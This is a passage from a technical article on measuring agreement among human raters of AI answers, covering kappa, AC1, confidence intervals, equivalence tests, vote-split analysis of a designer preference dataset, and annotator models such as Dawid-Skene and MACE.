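Differences in how often raters press the tie button also limit kappa. In the aesthetics study where tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%, the two raters at the extremes could agree on at most 74.3% of pairs. Even if they agreed on every pair where both chose a winner, Cohen's kappa could not exceed about 0.59. AC1 depends on the number of options offered. If a project adds a tie button that nobody presses, AC1's chance level drops from 50% to 25%, and 60% agreement yields an AC1 of 0.47 instead of 0.20.

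### When one label is rare

Preference votes in random order are evenly balanced, but many related judgements are not. Suppose two raters check 1,000 answers for harmful content, and each flags 50 of them (5%). They both flag 5 answers and both pass 905, so they agree on 91%. For Cohen's kappa, chance agreement is 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905, and for AC1 it is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095. This gives

$$\kappa = \frac{0.91 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} \approx 0.05 \qquad \text{AC1} = \frac{0.91 - 0.095}{1 - 0.095} \approx 0.90$$

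Kappa measures how far the raters agree beyond what their flagging rates would produce by chance. Chance agreement was only 9.5 points short of perfect, and the raters exceeded it by half a point. AC1 measures how far they agree beyond what random guessing would produce, and it infers how often they guess from how evenly they use the labels. Gwet's derivation assumes that a rater either knows the correct label or picks one at random, usually with equal chances. A rater who always guessed this way would flag half of the answers, so under this assumption a rater who flags only 5% is rarely guessing.

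That assumption fails if raters press "harmless" out of habit. Two raters who each flag a random 5% of answers without reading any will agree on 90.5% of answers and have an AC1 of about 0.90. A high AC1 is therefore no evidence that these raters are responding to the same thing in the answers.

A low kappa doesn't prove that raters can't tell harmful answers from harmless ones. Two raters who each judge 95% of harmful answers and 95% of harmless answers correctly, and whose mistakes are independent, would produce this same table if only about 3 in 1,000 answers were harmful. If half the answers were harmful, they would still agree 91% of the time, but kappa would be 0.82.

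The most useful number is the 5 answers that both raters flagged. If the raters flagged answers independently, they would both flag 2.5 on average, and 5 or more about one time in ten, so even 1,000 answers are too few to tell whether they agree more than chance. Reporting agreement on the rare label separately also helps. When one rater flags an answer, the other does so only 10% of the time.

High percent agreement can mislead, as an example from Gwet shows. Two raters classify 125 people and agree on 94.4% of them, yet Scott's pi, the two-rater form of Fleiss' kappa, is −0.03. Gwet treats the negative value as a paradox because raters who agree this often should have high reliability. But one rater put two people in the rare category and the other put five different people there, so the counts give no evidence that the raters can recognise that category.

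Recent papers on language models interpret high raw agreement with low kappa in opposite ways. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.000 on subsets where one annotator always chose the dominant label, attributes this to skewed labels, and treats high AC1 and raw agreement as signs of strong reliability. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) reports high agreement and low kappa among three models that answered "false" to nearly everything in one category, and concludes that the models did not agree on which answers to flag. The second interpretation is more cautious, but low kappa alone doesn't establish it either. An annotator who always gives the same label provides no evidence that they can tell the labels apart.

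Some researchers drop kappa for skewed data. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports raw agreement, AC1 and PABAK, a version of kappa that equals $2A - 1$ for two labels. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports alpha, kappa and raw agreement, which is better because readers can see when they conflict. A project can also avoid much of the skew by adding items that are likely to carry the rare label. Agreement on that enriched set shows whether raters can recognise harm, but not how often they would agree on ordinary traffic.

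### Confidence intervals

Agreement figures come from a sample of items, so they need a margin of error. *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa* (Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt, 1969) gives formulas for two raters, replacing earlier ones that mostly overstated the error. The bootstrap works for every coefficient here. For a dataset of 200 pairs, a program draws 200 pairs at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the votes on each pair together, recalculates agreement, and repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results gives the 95% confidence interval.

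The program also has to recalculate chance agreement in every round. Hughes (2022), in *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient*, shows that the customary bootstrap for alpha holds $D_e$ fixed, which makes the intervals far too narrow. Recalculating it helps, but in simulations with 4 to 16 items the intervals were still too narrow. For such small datasets, Hughes recommends a jackknife, which leaves out one item at a time and measures how much the result changes. Removing just one of the 12 items in Krippendorff's second example raises alpha from 0.743 to 0.857.

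Resampling single pairs assumes that the pairs are independent. When pairs come from a ranking of nine answers, as some of OpenAI's did, misreading one answer can affect eight pairs. For such a dataset, the program should resample whole prompts instead of single pairs.

Votes by the same rater are also correlated, because a rater's habits carry over from pair to pair. Gwet (2008), in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters*, points out that earlier variance formulas accounted for the sampling of items but not of raters. A bootstrap over items also ignores the sampling of raters. Its interval shows how much agreement would vary if the same raters judged new pairs, so agreement among different raters could fall well outside it.

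With a few dozen raters, a project can resample raters as well, excluding comparisons between a rater and their own duplicate. With three or four, no method gives a trustworthy interval for raters in general, but a project can easily recompute agreement with each rater left out in turn. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* did this and found that agreement on verdicts stayed between 70.2% and 73.8%, so the result did not depend on any single rater.

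### Verbal bands and the 0.6 threshold

Many papers describe kappa values using labels from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). Values up to 0.20 are "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and higher values "almost perfect". Landis and Koch called these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists sorted patients by how likely they were to have multiple sclerosis.

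Landis and Koch's bands for kappa have since become pass marks. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* calls a kappa of at least 0.60 an industry standard for strong agreement, although Landis and Koch call 0.60 "moderate". The paper adds that many texts ask for 0.80.

On two-way choices, a kappa of 0.6 requires 80% agreement, and 0.8 requires 90%. Researchers comparing Reddit summaries agreed on about 80% of pairs in one set and 65% in a set with closer answers, which gives kappas of 0.60 and 0.30. With a threshold of 0.6, the same people would pass on the first set and fall far short on the second. A fixed threshold therefore largely measures how different the answers are. It also gives projects a reason to drop close pairs, which are needed to find answers that raters can't tell apart.

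A threshold for single votes can also be the wrong test when a project uses averages. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, alpha for one annotator's grade was 0.571, below the level Krippendorff treats as reliable. But the project used the panel's average grade, which had a reliability of 0.802, so that is the relevant figure. By contrast, a kappa of 0.7 could be too low for a dataset in which one person's label decides whether a medical answer is safe.

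The bands are even less useful when the confidence interval for kappa is wide. If two raters agree on 70% of 200 forced choices, the 95% interval for their agreement runs from about 64% to 76%. The corresponding interval for kappa is about 0.27 to 0.53, which includes both "fair" and "moderate" values.

### What to report

A useful report gives enough detail for someone else to recalculate the coefficient and judge whether it suits the data. For an invented project, the main part could read:

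Twelve raters judged 200 pairs of answers to 200 prompts, with three votes per pair. We randomised the answer order for each rater. Raters chose "about the same" in 18% of votes, and we counted it as a third option. Pairwise agreement was 61% (95% interval 56% to 66%, resampling prompts), against 37% expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha for unordered labels was 0.38. All three raters agreed on 44% of pairs, two of three agreed on 51%, and all three differed on 5%. We removed no votes or pairs.

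The report should also describe the raters, their instructions and their working conditions. If the project filtered the data, the report should give the figures from before and after. For a rare label, it should include the full table of counts. If a few people gave most of the ratings, it should show how agreement changes when each of them is left out.

The breakdown of votes is worth reporting alongside average agreement, because very different datasets can have the same average. Agreement of 72% on two-way choices could mean that raters are unanimous on 44% of pairs and choose at random on the rest, or that every pair splits about 83 to 17 and raters choose at random on none.

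## Estimating how many pairs are decided by guessing

With only three to five votes per pair, a project can't reliably identify the pairs on which raters guessed, so it can't count them to find out how much guessing contributed to an average agreement figure. Five raters who each choose between two outputs at random will all agree 6.25% of the time (2 × 0.5⁵). If raters can't tell the outputs apart in any of 1,000 pairs, about 60 pairs should still get unanimous votes.

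A 5–0 vote is still some evidence that the raters were not guessing. Five independent raters who each have an 80% chance of picking the better answer are unanimous 33% of the time, about five times as often as raters who guess. But how far to trust a 5–0 vote depends on how common guessing is in the dataset. If raters guess on half the pairs and are 80% accurate on the rest, 16% of the unanimous pairs were decided by guessing. If they guess on 90% of the pairs, that share rises to 63%.

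It is even harder to show that a single pair is a toss-up. A non-significant test result is not enough to call a pair a tie. With five votes, even a 5–0 result has a p-value of 0.0625, above the usual 0.05 threshold, so this rule would label every pair in the dataset a tie. *Replication of null results* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem in replication research. Some projects count a replication as successful if neither study finds a significant effect, which is nearly always the case when both studies are small enough.

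### Showing that a preference is negligible

A non-significant result can still be consistent with a real preference, as the earlier example of 100 evenly split votes showed. In *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) call reporting such results as "no difference" one of the most widespread misinterpretations in science. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant test.

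Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first decides how large a preference would matter, say five points either side of 50%. Two one-sided tests then try to reject the possibility that the true share is 45% or less and the possibility that it is 55% or more. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the researcher can conclude that any preference is smaller than the margin. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between 45% and 55%. (The interval is 90% and not 95% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side.)

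Adapting Lakens's sample-size formula to a single share of votes gives

$$n \approx \left(\frac{(1.645 + 1.282) \times 0.5}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 860$$

for an 80% chance of success when raters really are split evenly. If the true share is 52%, which is still well inside the margin, 860 votes succeed only about 54% of the time. A ten-point margin needs about 215 votes. Hardly any project can afford either number for one pair, but a comparison of two models over many prompts can easily reach it.

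Combining the equivalence test with an ordinary significance test gives four possible outcomes:

| Votes | Share for answer A | 90% interval | Significant preference? | Shown to be within five points of even? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 55% | 37% to 73% | No | No |
| 1,000 | 51% | 48.4% to 53.6% | No | Yes |
| 5,000 | 52% | 50.8% to 53.2% | Yes | Yes |
| 1,000 | 58% | 55.4% to 60.6% | Yes | No |

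The result in the first row is undecided, so reporting it as a tie would be a mistake. The third row shows a real preference, but it is too small to matter by the chosen standard.

The margin is a judgement about consequences, so the team should set it before seeing the votes and explain it. Drug regulators conventionally require the 90% interval for the ratio between two drugs to fall between 0.80 and 1.25. No such convention exists for preferences between AI answers. Lakens suggests that researchers with no better basis use the smallest effect their study has enough power to detect. That is a poor rule here, because it gives smaller studies wider margins. With 20 votes, the margin would be roughly 30 points, and a 75–25 preference could be counted as a tie.

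### Eight chatbots with similar average scores

A study of ten chatbots shows how easily people can read too much into an equivalence test. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026), 47 people put 62 questions to each model and scored every answer from 1 to 5 for how faithfully it matched a reference answer written by experts. The team converted the scores into a deviation from 0% to 100%. Eight models averaged between 77.6% and 80.5%, and ordinary tests found no significant difference among them. All 28 pairs of these models also passed an equivalence test with a margin of five percentage points, which is a fifth of a step on the original scale. The paper calls the eight models "statistically indistinguishable".

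This result doesn't show that raters couldn't tell the models' answers apart. Nobody compared two answers head to head, and the test used averages over all 62 questions. Copilot and Perplexity are 0.3 points apart on average, but 20 points apart on one safety question. Participants also collected the answers themselves, so they scored different texts from one another and may have recognised some answers later, even without the model names.

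The test is also a problem because the methods section names an unpaired version, which treats the questions put to each model as unrelated samples. With the published spreads, that version gives a p-value of about 0.07 for Llama 4 Maverick against DeepSeek-V3.2, too high to establish equivalence. A paired test makes more sense because every model answered the same questions, and the published averages for each question are enough to run one. In the paired test, DeepSeek's deviation is 2.9 points higher than Llama's, with a 90% interval from 2.1 to 3.7. The two models are within five points of each other but clearly different, as in the third row of the table above.

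### Why three votes per pair are too few

Over thousands of pairs, the mix of unanimous and divided votes gives some indication of how many pairs are close, but not which ones. A project can therefore learn about its dataset as a whole without collecting 860 votes on each pair.

The average agreement between raters sets an upper limit on the share of pairs decided by guessing. Two raters agree half the time on coin-flip pairs and at most 100% of the time on the rest, so if a share $g$ of pairs are coin flips, agreement cannot exceed $1 - g/2$. If agreement is 68%, at most 64% of pairs are coin flips, and the share is that high only if raters always agree on the other 36%. The share could also be zero, because two raters who are each 80% accurate on every pair agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time.

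A third vote doesn't help. Suppose a share $q$ of all possible raters would choose the first answer in a pair, and let $v = (2q-1)^2$, which is 0 for an even split and 1 when everyone would choose the same answer. The chances that two, three or four raters all agree on that pair are

$$P_2 = \frac{1+v}{2} \qquad P_3 = \frac{1+3v}{4} \qquad P_4 = \frac{1+6v+v^2}{8}$$

Averaged over a dataset, the first two depend only on the mean of $v$, so how often two raters agree determines how often three will. With four votes, the mean of $v^2$ matters too. For the same mean of $v$, it is larger when a dataset mixes obvious pairs with pairs decided by guessing than when all its pairs are equally hard.

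| Result | Every rater 80% accurate on every pair | 36% obvious pairs, 64% coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters agree | 68% | 68% |
| Three raters agree | 52% | 52% |
| Four raters agree | 41.1% | 44.0% |
| Four raters split 3–1 | 43.5% | 32.0% |
| Four raters split 2–2 | 15.4% | 24.0% |

Even (2–2) splits are more useful than unanimous votes for telling these two datasets apart. To do so with 80% power, a project would need about 150 pairs if it counted even splits, but about 2,300 if it counted only unanimous votes. Datasets with three votes per pair, such as *SocialArena* and *AttuneBench*, can't be used for this comparison, however many pairs they contain.

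### Vote splits from ten graphic designers

A dataset of AI-generated graphic design has enough votes per pair to try this. In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), ten professional designers with four to ten years of experience compared images from four models: FLUX.2 max, GPT Image 1.5, Nano Banana 2 and Seedream 5.0 Lite. The designers worked through a freelance platform for about $90 an hour and did not know which model made each image. The prompts asked for designs such as posters, logos, flyers and invitations.

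The designers formed two separate groups of five. One group judged overall preference, mood, visual hierarchy, colour harmony and typographic craft. The other judged overall preference and whether the image followed the prompt's instructions on colour, layout and text. Each of the nine criteria had its own 80 prompts. For every prompt, a designer read the brief, then saw the four images two at a time and clicked "I prefer left" or "I prefer right", with no option for a tie. Four images make six pairs, so the dataset has 9 × 80 × 6 = 4,320 pairs with five votes each.

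These votes are not fully independent. The team used a Bradley-Terry model to turn each designer's choices on a prompt into a ranking of the four images, and analyzed the rankings. A designer who flipped a coin for each of the six pairs would contradict themselves on 62.5% of prompts, for instance by preferring the first image to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. The released data contain no such contradictions, so the six choices can't be separate guesses. A designer could still have ranked some images more or less at random.

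Across all nine criteria, the designers were unanimous on 17.3% of pairs, split 4–1 on 36.1% and split 3–2 on 46.6%. Coin-flippers would give 6.25%, 31.25% and 62.5%. Two designers picked at random agree on all 5–0 pairs, on 60% of 4–1 pairs and on 40% of 3–2 pairs, so pairwise agreement is

$$A = 0.173 + 0.6 \times 0.361 + 0.4 \times 0.466 \approx 57.6\%$$

Based on that figure alone, up to 85% of the pairs could have been decided by random guessing. The vote splits narrow the range, but not to a single value. Zhu and colleagues do not estimate how many pairs were guesses, so everything in the next table except the observed splits is a new calculation. In the table, "accuracy" means the chance that a designer picks the image most designers would prefer.

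| Possible mix of pairs | 5–0 | 4–1 | 3–2 | Pairs within five points of an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed in TASTE | 17.3% | 36.1% | 46.6% | Unknown |
| All coin flips | 6.3% | 31.3% | 62.5% | 100% |
| All at 70% accuracy | 16.5% | 38.6% | 44.9% | 0% |
| 47% at 79% accuracy, 53% coin flips | 17.3% | 36.1% | 46.6% | 53% |
| 4% obvious, 96% at 67% accuracy | 17.3% | 36.1% | 46.6% | 0% |
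| A smooth range from close to obvious | 17.4% | 35.8% | 46.8% | 18% |

The last three rows all fit the data but imply very different amounts of guessing. In the smooth version, the share of designers who would prefer the first image follows a bell-shaped (beta) distribution around 50%, with a standard deviation of about 20 points. This version has no separate group of coin-flip pairs and fits almost perfectly with only one adjustable number. It is probably the most realistic of the three, since there is no obvious reason for designs to come in just two levels of difficulty.

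The 53% is still useful as an upper limit, because no mix with a larger share of exact coin flips can reproduce these splits. If the 4,320 pairs were independent, the limit's 95% interval would run from about 39% to 68%. Pairs from the same prompt are not independent, which probably makes the true uncertainty larger.

If the mix with 53% coin flips were correct, 72% of the 3–2 pairs would be coin flips, along with 46% of the 4–1 pairs and 19% of the unanimous ones. Throwing out the 3–2 pairs would then remove many real preferences and leave many guesses behind. Zhu and colleagues treat every 3–2 split as a coin flip when they calculate one of their ceilings for models trained on the data, but none of these mixes justifies that simplification.

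In all of these mixes, a coin-flip pair is one that splits designers evenly, either because each of them is guessing or because half firmly prefer one option and half the other. Only repeated votes from the same designers on the same pair can distinguish these cases.

Adding one more vote per pair would hardly help. With six votes, even splits would make up 21.1% of pairs in the mix with 53% coin flips and 20.5% in the mix with none, so a project would need about 30,000 pairs to detect the difference. Collecting many votes on a small random sample is far more efficient. If 50 people judged each of 100 pairs, the first image would get between 22 and 28 votes in about 36 pairs in the mix with 53% coin flips, 23 in the smooth version and 6 in the mix with 4% obvious pairs. That takes 5,000 votes, less than a quarter of the 21,600 in TASTE, but it requires 50 qualified raters instead of five.

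### Testing for random rankings

Zhu and colleagues instead tested whether the rankings contain any shared preference. Their first test used Kendall's tau, a measure of how similar two rankings are. For four images, which form six pairs, tau is the number of image pairs that two designers order the same way minus the number they order differently, with the result divided by six. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and 0 on average for random ones. For each prompt, they averaged tau over the ten pairs of designers, then compared the spread of these averages with what random rankings would produce. A second test made the same comparison for the vote splits.

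On every criterion, at least one of the two tests rejected random ranking with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰. Average tau ranged from 0.10 for colour harmony to 0.22 for correct text, or pairwise agreement of 55% to 61%. (Agreement is $(1+\tau)/2$, so the overall average of 0.152 gives 57.6% again.) For comparison, the team drew random groups of five people and four items from older datasets. Average tau was 0.14 for sushi, 0.22 for films and 0.30 for photo-style AI images, so the designers agreed about graphic design about as much as people agreed about sushi and films.

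Rejecting randomness shows that some pairs were not decided by guessing, but not how many. If 10% of pairs were obvious and 90% were coin flips, 15.6% would have unanimous votes instead of 6.25%. For the 480 pairs on one criterion, that is about 75 unanimous votes instead of 30, so the test would very probably reject randomness even though designers were guessing on nine pairs out of ten. The authors recommend running these tests before training on any new preference data. This is a sensible first check, but data can pass it even when most pairs were decided by guessing.

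### Few voting cycles do not rule out factions

The third test is for voting cycles. Even if every rater has a consistent ranking, the majority may not. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) gives the standard example of three voters who rank three candidates ABC, BCA and CAB. Two voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

If five raters ranked four images at random, such a cycle would occur on 21.1% of prompts. In TASTE, the rate was between 6% and 15% depending on the criterion, and it was significantly below the random rate on four of the nine criteria. Zhu and colleagues argue that factions with incompatible tastes would push the rate above 21.1%. They conclude that the low rates rule out factions and that designers share one weak order of preference, with individual noise.

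A simple case shows that this argument fails. Suppose three designers rank the images ABCD and two rank them DCBA. The two groups disagree on every pair, but the three always outvote the two, so the majority's order is ABCD and there is never a cycle. Cycles are also impossible whenever an odd number of raters split into two groups with fixed rankings.

Voting theory supports this. Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman (2003), in *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*, proved that with three options and a very large sample, random rankings produce more cycles than any other mix of preferences, unless the majority preference in the whole population is itself a cycle. Most kinds of faction therefore make cycles rarer. Barbaro and Kurella used surveys from 253 elections in 59 countries to reconstruct how voters ranked parties or candidates. They found no robust cycle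 in any election, although voters in these countries clearly divide into camps.

Some factions do produce cycles in small panels. Tsetlin and colleagues describe a population in which about half the people rank three options ABC, a quarter CAB and a quarter BCA. Panels of five drawn from it would have a cycle about 29% of the time, compared with 7% for random rankings. A high rate of cycles would therefore have been evidence of factions of this kind, but a low rate is not evidence against factions in general.

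Other results in TASTE rule out the most extreme case, in which three designers share one ranking and the other two have the reverse. Such a panel would have an average tau of −0.2 and split 3–2 on every pair. The actual designers had a positive tau on every criterion and were unanimous on 17.3% of pairs. Milder factions, which agree about bad designs but disagree about good ones, could pass all three tests.

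The best way to look for factions is to check which raters agree with each other. Zhu and colleagues did this and describe one outlier in each group of five, not two camps. In the first group, the same designer was in the pair that disagreed most on each of the five criteria. In the second group, another designer was in that pair on three of the four criteria. This is better evidence against large factions than the cycle rates are. It doesn't show why the outliers disagreed. They may have guessed more often than their colleagues or had different taste.

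## Estimating rater accuracy without known answers

Researchers who don't know which answers are better can still estimate how often each rater is right by comparing how often different raters agree. The method depends on the raters' mistakes being independent. If their mistakes are correlated, the method can rank the worst raters as the best.

### Three raters with independent errors

Suppose three raters judge the same large set of preference pairs. Raters 1 and 2 agree on 70% of pairs, raters 1 and 3 on 62%, and raters 2 and 3 on 57.5%. Assume that every pair has one better answer, that rater $j$ picks it with probability $p_j$ (their accuracy), and that a mistake by one rater makes a mistake by another no more or less likely. In a two-way choice, two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

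$$A_{12} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2) \quad\Rightarrow\quad 2A_{12}-1 = (2p_1-1)(2p_2-1)$$

Write $a_j$ for $2p_j - 1$, which is 0 for a rater who guesses and 1 for a rater who is always right. The three agreement rates give $a_1a_2 = 0.40$, $a_1a_3 = 0.24$ and $a_2a_3 = 0.15$. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves only rater 1:

$$a_1^2 = \frac{0.40 \times 0.24}{0.15} = 0.64$$

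So $a_1$ is 0.8, and it follows that $a_2$ is 0.5 and $a_3$ is 0.3. The raters' accuracies are 90%, 75% and 65%.

Given these figures, the project should count votes differently. A majority vote among the three raters would be right 87% of the time, less often than rater 1 alone. Even when raters 2 and 3 both disagree with rater 1, rater 1 is right 62% of the time.

The estimates need a lot of data. With 200 shared pairs, the agreement between raters 2 and 3 could easily be 54% instead of 57.5%. That would make $a_1^2$ equal to 1.2, which is impossible because no rater can be right more than 100% of the time. To estimate rater 1's accuracy to within about five percentage points, the three raters would all need to rate the same 2,500 or so pairs.

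If all raters are equally accurate, a single agreement rate is enough. Then $2A - 1 = (2p-1)^2$, and

$$p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

This formula also assumes that all pairs are equally hard. If some are easier than others, the formula overstates average accuracy. In the extreme case, where raters always get some pairs right and guess at random on the rest, average accuracy equals the agreement rate.

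| Pairwise agreement | Accuracy if all pairs are equally hard | Accuracy if pairs are either obvious or coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 66% | 55% |
| 60% | 72% | 60% |
| 70% | 82% | 70% |
| 80% | 89% | 80% |
| 90% | 95% | 90% |

If raters are equally accurate and right at least half the time on every pair, their average accuracy lies between the values in the last two columns. The graphic designers in TASTE agreed on 57.6% of pairs, so on these assumptions they picked the majority's favourite between 58% and 69% of the time.

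### The Dawid-Skene model

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, studied a more general version of the problem. Several doctors take a history from the same patient and write down different answers, and nobody knows the true one. There can be more than two possible answers, some answers can be rarer than others, and a doctor can make some kinds of mistakes more often than others.

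Their approach is a latent-truth model, meaning a statistical model that infers unseen correct labels and each rater's reliability from the votes alone. It has three parts:

- $z_i$ is the true label of item $i$.
- $\pi_k$ is the share of items whose true label is $k$.
- $\theta_{jkl}$ is the probability that rater $j$ gives label $l$ when the true label is $k$. For each rater, these probabilities form a confusion matrix, with a row for each true label and a column for each label the rater can give.

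The model also assumes that raters' votes on an item are independent once its true label is fixed. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this the key assumption.

If the project knew the true labels, it could work out the confusion matrices by counting. If it knew the matrices, it could work out the probable labels. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm starts with a rough guess at the labels and alternates between the two calculations. The expectation step finds the probability that item $i$ has true label $k$, given the votes $y_{ij}$:

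$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{\pi_k \prod_j \theta_{jk\,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{k'} \pi_{k'} \prod_j \theta_{jk'\,y_{ij}}}$$

The maximisation step recounts the label shares and the confusion matrices, with each item counting towards each label in proportion to its probability. Over $N$ items,

$$\pi_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \gamma_{ik} \qquad \theta_{jkl} = \frac{\sum_{i:\,y_{ij}=l} \gamma_{ik}}{\sum_i \gamma_{ik}}$$

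where the sums for $\theta$ cover only the items that rater $j$ judged. The two steps repeat until the numbers stop changing.

The expectation step can overturn a majority vote. In an example from *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014), two mediocre raters choose label 1 and a better rater chooses label 2, which is the true label for 80% of items. The calculation gives an 89% probability that label 2 is correct for this item. If both labels were equally common, the probability would still be about 66%, because the third rater is so much more reliable than the other two.

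### One iteration by hand

Suppose three raters check ten answers for a dangerous error, such as advising bleach on wool. The starting probability that an answer contains an error is the share of raters who flagged it.

| Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Number of answers | Starting probability of an error | After one iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Error | Error | 2 | 100% | 98% |
| Error | Error | Fine | 2 | 67% | 90% |
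| Error | Fine | Fine | 1 | 33% | 27% |
| Fine | Fine | Error | 2 | 33% | 10% |
| Fine | Fine | Fine | 3 | 0% | 2% |

The maximisation step comes first. The ten answers' starting probabilities of error add up to 4.33, so the estimated share with an error is 43%. Rater 1 flagged the five answers in the first three rows, whose probabilities add up to 3.67, so rater 1 catches an estimated 3.67/4.33 = 85% of errors. The same five answers account for 1.33 of the 5.67 answers expected to be fine, which gives a false alarm rate of 24%. The same calculation gives rater 2 an estimated catch rate of 77% and a false alarm rate of 12%, and rater 3 rates of 62% and 24%.

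The expectation step then applies these rates to each row. For the second row, the two possibilities have weights

$$\text{error: } 0.433 \times 0.846 \times 0.769 \times 0.385 = 0.108 \qquad \text{fine: } 0.567 \times 0.235 \times 0.118 \times 0.765 = 0.012$$

and 0.108/(0.108 + 0.012) is 90%. The third and fourth rows each have one flag and started at 33%, but they end up at 27% and 10% because a flag from rater 1 is better evidence than one from rater 3.

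If the iterations continue, the probabilities on these ten answers drift towards 0% and 100% and rater 2 ends up with a perfect score, although ten answers are too few to show that anyone is perfect. Dawid and Skene describe EM as a "slow but sure" way to find the best-fitting values, but the best fit to a small dataset can be absurd. The algorithm can also stop at a solution that fits better than similar ones but is not the best overall, so it is worth running it from several starting points.

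### Left and right are arbitrary labels

In a preference task, what "left" and "right" mean depends on the order of the answers, unlike "error" and "fine", which mean the same thing for every answer. If the order is random, the better answer is on the left half the time, so the label shares are already known to be 50% each.

A rater's confusion matrix then has two free numbers, the chance of choosing left when the left answer is better and the chance of choosing right when the right answer is better. Suppose these are 85% and 65%. Their average, 75%, is the rater's accuracy. The rater also chooses left in 60% of all comparisons, which is a position bias. The accuracy and the position bias together determine the whole matrix. Toloka's paired-comparison tool, *crowdkit.aggregation.pairwise.noisy_bt.NoisyBradleyTerry*, likewise estimates a rater's skill and probability of choosing the left item.

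*Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) uses the term "one-coin model" for a model that gives each rater a single accuracy, and "two-coin model" for a two-label model that gives each rater a separate accuracy for each label. If a project randomises the order separately for each rater and finds no position bias, the one-coin model is enough, and the three-rater calculation above applies directly.

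Adding a "no difference" label means each rater's matrix needs three numbers, ignoring position bias. For pairs with a real difference, it needs the chance that the rater chooses the better answer and the chance that they press "no difference". The remainder is the chance that they choose the worse answer. For pairs without a real difference, it needs only the chance that they press "no difference". A rater who rarely presses the button can therefore be as good at spotting differences as one who presses it often. But the label also requires the project to assume that some pairs really have no better answer and that all raters are trying to identify the same pairs.

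### What later models add

Dawid and Skene's model gives each rater the same error rates on every item with the same true label. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, add item difficulty. In their model, called GLAD, the chance that rater $i$ labels item $j$ correctly is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_i\beta_j}}$$

where $\alpha_i$ is ability and $1/\beta_j$ is difficulty. A rater with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time when $\beta_j$ is 1, but 55% when it is 0.1. On the hardest possible items everyone is at 50%, which is what happens on an indistinguishable pair.

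In a simulation with 50 raters and equal numbers of easy and hard images, GLAD got 4.5% of labels wrong, compared with 8.4% for Dawid-Skene and 11.2% for majority vote. Good raters were right on 95% of hard images and bad raters on 54%. The published error rates fit a crowd with about 25 bad raters for each good one, which makes the test unusually difficult. The paper gives the reverse ratio, 25 good raters for each bad one, but majority vote would then make almost no mistakes. On 160 real photographs of smiles, GLAD matched expert labels 78% of the time and majority vote 72%, a difference of ten photographs.

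*Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) uses a simpler model of carelessness, in which a rater gives the correct label with probability $\theta$ and otherwise answers from habit, for example by always choosing the first option. On two-way choices with no position bias, $\theta$ equals $2p-1$, the same quantity as in the three-rater calculation. The model resembles the careful-or-coin-flip model from *How Humans Help LLMs*, except that careful raters in MACE never make mistakes.

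MACE improved on simpler methods more in identifying good raters than in correcting labels. The evaluation used three language tasks with known answers. On one of them, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, MACE's trust scores had a correlation of 0.91 with raters' true accuracy, compared with 0.70 for average Cohen's kappa. Its inferred labels were 93% correct, compared with 90% for majority vote. On a task where nearly everyone was right, MACE and majority vote both got 99% of labels right, but kappa's correlation with rater accuracy fell to 0.13. MACE's correlation on that task was 0.90 when it was fitted with a prior that expected raters to be either very reliable or very unreliable, but only 0.44 without that prior.

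Another extension uses the content of the items. In *Learning From Crowds*, Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010) train a classifier while estimating the labels and the raters' error rates. The classifier's prediction replaces the fixed share $\pi_k$, so an item that looks like a cancer starts with a higher probability of being one. They tested this on 2,115 mammogram findings with biopsy results and five simulated radiologists. They scored how well the estimated labels separated cancers from harmless findings, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Training everything together scored 0.972, compared with 0.921 for estimating the labels before training the classifier. With four real radiologists and 75 lesions, it was only slightly better than majority vote, at 0.944 against 0.937.

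A reward model is the natural classifier for preference data. However, it may learn a habit that most raters share, such as favouring long answers, and then raise the estimated accuracy of the raters who show that habit most strongly.

Bradley-Terry models can also include rater quality. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, call their version Crowd-BT. It gives rater $k$ a probability $\eta_k$ of reporting the true preference and reversing it otherwise, so that

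$$P(y_1 \succ_k y_2) = \eta_k\,\sigma(g) + (1-\eta_k)\,\sigma(-g)$$

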